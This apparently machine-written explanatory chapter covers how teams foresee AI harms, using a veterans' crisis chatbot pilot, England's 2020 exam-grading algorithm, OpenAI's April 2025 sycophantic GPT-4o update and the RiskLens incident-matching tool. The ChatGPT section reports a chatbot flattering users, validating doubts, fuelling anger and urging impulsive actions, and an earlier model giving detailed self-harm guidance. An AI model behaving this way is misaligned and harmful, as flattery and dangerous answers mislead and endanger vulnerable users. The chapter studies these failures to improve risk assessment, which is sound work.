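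Harm to other callers would be very hard to detect in the first stage, when the crisis line receives about one extra call every four or five days. The queue would grow only as the service expanded, so the team should base its decision about the crisis line on the calculation and the supervisor's staffing figures, not on a successful pilot.

Before each stage, the team should also decide what would make it pause. It could stop adding veterans if waiting times on the crisis line rise by a minute, and suspend the chatbot if the nurse finds a missed disclosure that the second program did not flag. If the supplier replaces the language model, the team should return to step 3. Someone must have the authority to switch the chatbot off at any hour, and the VA needs enough staff to call the veterans who were relying on it, because withdrawing it without contacting them could leave them in danger.

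### The price of combining methods

Using several methods makes sense because each directs attention to different harms. The threat model leads a team to consider Carl, and STPA leads it to consider the scheduling clerk. A team that used only one of these methods could easily miss the other person. The warfarin study also suggests that different methods find different harms, although different people applied each method.

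The most obvious drawback is the time required. Rismani and colleagues spent a total of 60 to 72 hours on the six analyses of the text-to-image system. If five methods gave the VA's team 30 entries each, reviewing all 150 at ten minutes each would take another 25 hours. The team would spend much of that time on duplicates, such as the missed disclosure, which appears in the matrix, the STPA and the FMEA.

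Duplicate entries are useful up to a point. If two people find the same harm by different routes, the team can be more confident that it is real, and each route may suggest a different remedy. The team should merge the entries but keep the causes. It can also use the list to fill in any forms the law requires. Article 27 of the AI Act partly allows this by letting deployers build on an existing data protection assessment.

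Diluted responsibility is a more serious problem. If the model's developer checks for weapons and cyberattacks, the app's supplier checks for software faults, and the VA checks data protection, all three could approve the chatbot without anyone considering whether veterans will stop seeing their friends. The more reviews a product has passed, the easier it is for each reviewer to assume that another has covered the awkward parts. Naming one owner for each harm helps only with harms already on the list. To find others, the decision-maker could ask every reviewer what they did not examine and compare the answers before approving the pilot.

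A small team cannot do all of this for every feature, but it should repeat the relevant parts of steps 2 to 8 when it changes how the chatbot responds to suicidal messages, even if that delays the release by several weeks.

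## Incident records: what was foreseen and what was missed

Organisations rarely publish both what their reviewers said before a launch and what went wrong afterwards. Both are public for the algorithm used to grade England's school-leavers in 2020 and for an April 2025 update to ChatGPT. In each case, someone had warned of a harm similar to the one that followed.

### England's exam grades in 2020

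In March 2020, the UK government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the coronavirus. The exams included A levels, which decide most university places. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had advised ministers to try holding the exams with social distancing or, failing that, to delay them. It now had to produce grades without exams.

Teachers estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. An algorithm then predicted the spread of grades at each school, mainly from the school's past results in that subject, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*. It adjusted the teachers' grades to fit this prediction, using the rankings to decide which students' grades to change. For groups of fewer than 15 students, it gave more weight to the teachers' estimates, because statistics about very small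 groups are unreliable.

Ofqual tested 11 or 12 models on data from 2019 and chose the most accurate. Excluding schools with fewer than ten entries in a subject, the predictions were within one grade for more than 90 per cent of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. This test was lenient, because a predicted B counted as accurate for a student who had earned an A, even if the student needed that A for a university place. Ofqual also compared the results of different social and ethnic groups and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias.

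There were several warnings before the results came out. Three appear in the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), in which Ofqual's leaders answered questions from MPs. Dickens reported the July warning in the education newspaper *Schools Week*.

- On 16 March, Ofqual told ministers that adjusting teachers' estimates fairly for every student would be "challenging, if not impossible".
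- On 1 May, a paper for a group of ministers warned of widespread dissatisfaction with the grades and a loss of public confidence.
- In July, the committee's MPs said they were "extremely concerned" that the model seemed to have no way of checking whether disadvantaged groups had lost out.
- On 7 August, a briefing for the prime minister's office described the risk to unusually able students, and the effect on small classes, including those in private schools.

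Ofqual had even estimated that the algorithm might get about 0.2 per cent of results badly wrong, for example when an excellent student attended a school with poor past results. At A level, that would be about 1,400 grades. Its legal advice was that extra rules for such students would be arbitrary, so Ofqual left them to appeal after the results came out.

On 13 August, students learned that the algorithm had lowered 39.1 per cent of the A-level grades their teachers had submitted, or about 281,000. Most fell by one grade, but about 25,000 fell by two or more. After four days of protest, the government restored the teachers' grades.

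The figures of 0.2 and 39.1 per cent are so far apart because Ofqual and the students disagreed about what counted as a wrong grade. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, gave MPs the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80 per cent chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 have a bad day in the exam and get a B. The algorithm in effect gave 200 students a B without an exam. The totals would look normal, but each of the 1,000 could reasonably expect an A. Taylor said the "fundamental mistake" was to believe that the public would ever accept this.

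The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, a review of the grading systems used across the UK, found that regulators had mostly checked results for whole groups and had reviewed few individual grades before results day. Where they tested whether the public would accept the system, they asked mainly about the process and not about its effect on individuals. A team could make the same mistake with the veterans' chatbot if it asked veterans whether they would like support while they wait, but not how they would feel if a low distress score delayed their appointment.

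### A forecast that was right about the direction and wrong about the size

Ofqual also forecast one side effect numerically, so its forecast can be compared with the results. Teachers tend to be optimistic, so students in small classes, where teachers' grades counted for more, would benefit. Ofqual could have kept national totals steady by marking down students in larger classes, but it judged that this would be worse. It accepted that grades would rise in subjects with many small classes, and ran a simulation in which teachers placed 30 per cent of students one grade too high.

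In the simulation, the share of German students with an A or A* was 5.0 percentage points above the statistical prediction, but the real figure was 15.8 points. For Latin, the figures were 4.4 points in the simulation and 19.7 in reality. The comparison is rough, because the simulation used entries from 2019 and the real figures cover only students whose earlier exam results were on file. But Ofqual clearly foresaw the effect and greatly underestimated it, probably because teachers were more generous than it had assumed.

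Private schools have many small classes. The share of their A-level grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Taylor replied that the algorithm had reduced private schools' advantage. Both statements can be true, because Taylor compared the results with the teachers' unadjusted grades and the critics compared them with the previous year's.

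Ofqual had accepted these risks partly because students could sit exams in the autumn and universities might hold places for them until January. By July this was no longer realistic, because schools had not reopened and there were no arrangements for late entry to university. If Ofqual and ministers had made the autumn exams a written condition of going ahead, they would have had to reconsider the plan a month before results day.

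### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users. The update made the chatbot sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the chatbot also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

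OpenAI had carried out four main kinds of check. The table combines OpenAI's account of them with *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | No test measured sycophancy |
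| Safety tests | Among the best of the candidate versions | Most looked for direct harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily | People may like flattery that is bad for them |
| Hands-on testing by specialists | Some felt that something was slightly off | OpenAI gave this less weight than the numbers |

The safety tests included questions about suicide and health, but a flattering chatbot can do harm over weeks of friendly conversation without anyone asking it for something dangerous. This supports the objection that a team focused on bad actors may overlook harm from ordinary use.

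The two accounts differ on how clear the specialists' warning was. According to OpenAI, no one explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if that discussion never became part of the formal test results.

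OpenAI launched the update because users in the trial liked it, and now calls this decision "the wrong call". It traced the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked useful, including one that trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery. A team that reviewed each change separately could easily have approved all of them.

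The harm this particular update did is difficult to estimate. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a rare effect could have reached many of them in three days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. But these cases were not limited to the days when the update was live, and OpenAI replaced the update with a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic.

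OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when its quantitative results are good. But commercial pressure remains. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

### A warning from 2020

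OpenAI says it saw much less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year before the update. But some of its staff had worried about emotional dependence since 2020, when the company supplied the model behind Replika, an app that lets people create an AI companion. Replika users wrote online that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicide, and it sometimes replied with disturbing, detailed guidance.

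Some staff thought it too risky to let Replika use the model, while others argued that adults should be free to choose. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

OpenAI's researchers had also studied emotional attachment to ChatGPT before the update. In late 2024, they and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that the chatbot caused them, since lonely people may use it more, but it was a good reason to be suspicious of a trial that counted more frequent use as success. OpenAI has said that its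 research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its pre-launch checks.

### Unimagined, judged unlikely, or accepted

Failures of anticipation involve three kinds of harm: those nobody imagined, those people imagined but judged unlikely, and those they expected and accepted. The two launches include examples of each, although some are hard to classify.

| Harm or cause of harm | What people knew before launch | Group |
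|---|---|---|
| An excellent student at a weak school gets a poor grade | Ofqual estimated the number of anomalies and relied on appeals | Accepted |
| Private schools gain from their small classes | Ofqual knew about the effect but underestimated it | Accepted |
| Autumn exams come too late to help students who lost university places | Ofqual and ministers expected these exams to limit the damage | Judged unlikely |
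| ChatGPT flatters people and endorses bad ideas | OpenAI had discussed the risk but had no test for it | Judged unlikely |
| Several useful changes combine to make the model sycophantic | Each change had looked beneficial on its own | Probably unimagined |

Whether a harm was foreseen depends partly on how precisely one describes it. OpenAI's staff had foreseen in 2020, in general terms, that people could become dependent on a chatbot, but nobody seems to have predicted that a particular mix of training signals would make the problem worse in April 2025. It also depends on whose knowledge counts, because a tester may have imagined a harm that never came up when managers decided to launch.

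Each group calls for a different response. A team that failed to imagine a harm needs better ways to search for harms, such as STPA or interviews with former patients. If the team imagined the harm but judged it unlikely, a test might have changed that judgment. If it accepted the harm, a longer list of harms would have made no difference, and the question is whether the right people made the decision.

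Two cases cannot show how common each group is. They are also unusual, because both caused a public outcry, and journalists and MPs then looked for earlier warnings. Many harms that nobody foresaw probably attract less attention because there is no ignored warning to find.

### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. It can also distort memory, so a tester who felt vaguely uneasy in April may by November sincerely remember a clear warning.

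Ministers received Ofqual's warnings about the grades system before the 2020 results, which is good evidence that the problem was not recognised only in hindsight. BBC News' *Ofqual warned grades system would not win public support* reports that Boris Johnson called the leader of the opposition "Captain Hindsight" that September, after he asked when the prime minister had first known about the problem. The evidence about what was foreseen with ChatGPT is weaker, because much of it is what employees remembered months later.

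Even a warning dated before the incident can look more impressive in hindsight than it was. If testers raise concerns about ten updates and only one update harms anyone, investigators will find the concern about that one and ask why nobody listened, but they will have no reason to look at the other nine. The managers, who heard all ten concerns, may have thought the testers worried about everything.

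The managers may still have been wrong to launch. If each concern takes two weeks to investigate, investigating all ten would take 20 weeks, and that delay may be reasonable if it avoids a serious harm. It is fair to judge the decision by what a careful reviewer would have done with the information available that day, and by what that would have meant giving up. OpenAI could have held back an optional update while it built a test for sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022. Ofqual had far less room to delay, because students needed grades in August and ministers had already ruled out exams.

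Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by asking outsiders to review the pre-launch documents without telling them what happened. Investigators should also include documents from launches that went well. If the outsiders would have stopped most of those launches too, their decision to stop the harmful one is weak evidence that the harm was foreseeable.

### What incident databases contain

Incident databases let a team learn from other people's products. The AI Incident Database includes harms and near-harms, and a similar collection, AIAAIC, also covers controversies. Both rely heavily on public reports. A typical AIAAIC entry describes what happened, the system involved, the kind of risk and the reported effects.

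Researchers often add their own labels to incident records. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025), Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues used three language models to search 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database for cases in which people had relied on an AI system without checking it properly. They counted an entry only if all three models agreed, and one of the researchers checked the ratings. The number of such cases rose as AI spread, while their share of all incidents stayed fairly steady. The share is more informative than the number, because the number also rises when journalists pay more attention to AI.

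But even the share depends on which harms come to light. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court document citing six cases that a language model had invented. Judges and opposing lawyers look up citations, so someone was likely to notice. If a man leaves his wife on a chatbot's bad advice, nobody has the job of checking, and he may never think of the chatbot as the cause.

Companies can also miss harms in their own data. Before the 2025 crises became public, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or distress. When the company later examined a sample of conversations, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. The *New York Times* found nearly 50 crises. The two figures measure different things, and OpenAI's does not show that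 ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms. Still, the gap suggests that incident databases might include only a small part of the problem.

Harms to indirect stakeholders are especially likely to be missing from incident records. A caller who gave up waiting for the crisis line would not connect the wait with the veterans' chatbot, so no newspaper would report the case as an AI incident.

Databases also rarely record how many people used a system without trouble, so they cannot be used to estimate how likely a harm is. Ten reports about one chatbot and two about another might mean the first is more dangerous, or only that it has many more users. Because most entries start from the harm, they seldom record whether a reviewer had foreseen it. Reporters had to interview dozens of employees to find that out for ChatGPT.

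### RiskLens: matching new products with past incidents

A team with a new product could not read thousands of incidents, and the useful ones may involve very different products. Farsight, the tool tested at Google, finds relevant news reports by comparing their text with a developer's prompt. *RiskLens* describes a system that also compares structured features. Its data include 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC and 10,443 AI products from Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new products.

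GPT-4o first describes every product and incident using the same eight features: the technology, the type of model, the field of use, the setting, the scale, the users, the way people interact with it and the kind of output. The system then scores each pair of product and incident:

score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β₉s + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident share a feature and 0 otherwise, and s measures how similar their descriptions are. The β values are weights the system learns from examples, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The user sees the five highest-scoring incidents, along with a language model's suggestions about how something similar could happen to the product and what might prevent it.

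To test the ranking, the researchers compared RiskLens's top five incidents with those from a generic baseline for each of 50 products that the system had not seen in training. The baseline used only the similarity of the descriptions. After they removed identical recommendations, 246 pairs remained. A judge that did not know which method had produced which incident preferred the RiskLens choice in 212 of them, or 86.2 per cent. For 150 products from the following 20 months, the figure was 85.3 per cent.

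For an email marketing tool, for example, RiskLens selected an incident in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while the baseline selected one in which Amazon's voice assistant had suggested a dangerous challenge to a user. The first incident is more useful to a company whose customers might send fraudulent emails.

### GPT-4o as teacher and examiner

GPT-4o judged these comparisons, and it had also supplied the training labels by rating 50,000 pairs of products and incidents for relevance. RiskLens learned its weights by imitating those ratings, while the baseline had no such training. The 86.2 per cent therefore shows that RiskLens learned to choose incidents that GPT-4o rates as relevant, which is not quite the same as choosing incidents that would help a team.

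The researchers partly addressed this problem by having one of them judge 50 of the pairs and a second check those judgements. Their judgements matched GPT-4o's on 86 per cent of the pairs (a kappa of 0.71). This is reassuring for obvious cases such as the phishing emails, but both researchers had worked on RiskLens, and neither was choosing incidents for a product of their own.

One of the baseline's wins is particularly relevant to the veterans' chatbot. For a business tool that helps companies make urgent decisions, RiskLens chose an incident about ChatGPT's use of people's conversations as training data. The baseline chose one in which an insurer's algorithm had denied care to patients who reportedly still needed it. GPT-4o preferred the second because the insurer's algorithm and the business tool both made consequential decisions automatically. RiskLens weighted shared technology most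 heavily, so it might show the VA's team many chatbot incidents but none in which a score had delayed someone's care.

The researchers also tested RiskLens with 21 people, mostly graduate students and researchers who knew AI well. Each drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks, explored the incidents that RiskLens recommended, and revised the diagram. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. There was no comparison group, so the improvement may come from spending more time on the task. Nobody else rated the plans, and in the Privy study, participants' opinions of their own plans poorly predicted experts' opinions.

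One participant said the incidents had replaced a "gut feeling" with evidence that made the ratings easier to defend. A real case proves that a harm is possible, but the database cannot show how often it happens, so a vivid story may lead someone to give a rare event a high rating.

The participants' criticisms may be more useful than their ratings. They wanted to know which vulnerable groups an incident had affected, which country's laws applied and what safeguards had been in place. In response, the researchers added 13 features, including how the system had failed, and made similar changes to the judge's instructions. GPT-4o then chose the new version over the baseline in 91.4 per cent of pairs. This is not clearly an improvement on the earlier 86.2 per cent, because the revised instructions covered some of the same things as the new features.

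No one has yet run the hardest test of RiskLens, which is whether its warnings come true. The researchers could take products launched in 2024, list the incidents that RiskLens would have recommended at the time, and compare them with the kinds of harm people reported over the next two years. Shebl and colleagues' study of hospital antibiotics made a similar comparison for FMEA.

### Why prevented harms leave no record

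Comparing predictions with incidents still has a serious flaw, because it leaves out the harms that teams foresaw and prevented. Suppose 100 products each have one serious defect that will cause harm if nobody fixes it. The teams foresee the harm in 80 cases and prevent it in 60. The other 40 products cause harm, which the teams had foreseen in only 20 cases. Incident records would therefore show that the teams foresaw 50% of the harms, when they actually foresaw 80%.

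| | Foreseen | Not foreseen | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevented, so no incident | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Happened, so possibly in a database | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| All | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Suppose that, of 100 potential serious harms, teams foresee 80 and prevent 60 of those. Forty incidents remain, 20 of them foreseen, so someone who studied only the incidents would conclude that teams foresee half of all serious harms and then do nothing about them. If teams became better at acting on warnings and prevented 75 of the 80, only 25 incidents would remain, five of them foreseen. The foreseen share of incidents would fall from 50 to 20 per cent, and foresight would appear to have got worse.

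OpenAI's break with Replika shows how hard it is to count such successes, because nobody can identify the people who would otherwise have been harmed. The break may have protected some vulnerable people from a model that gave dangerous answers, or those people may have found another companion app the same week.

Teams can keep some record of prevention by logging each design change they make because of a possible harm and each near-miss that a safeguard catches. If a nurse at the VA reads a doubtful chat and reaches a veteran in time, the team should log what the chatbot missed and what the nurse did. For less dangerous harms, the team can also compare clinics. It might introduce a reminder that the chatbot does not replace counselling at half of the pilot clinics a month before the others, then count how many veterans in each group keep their first appointment.
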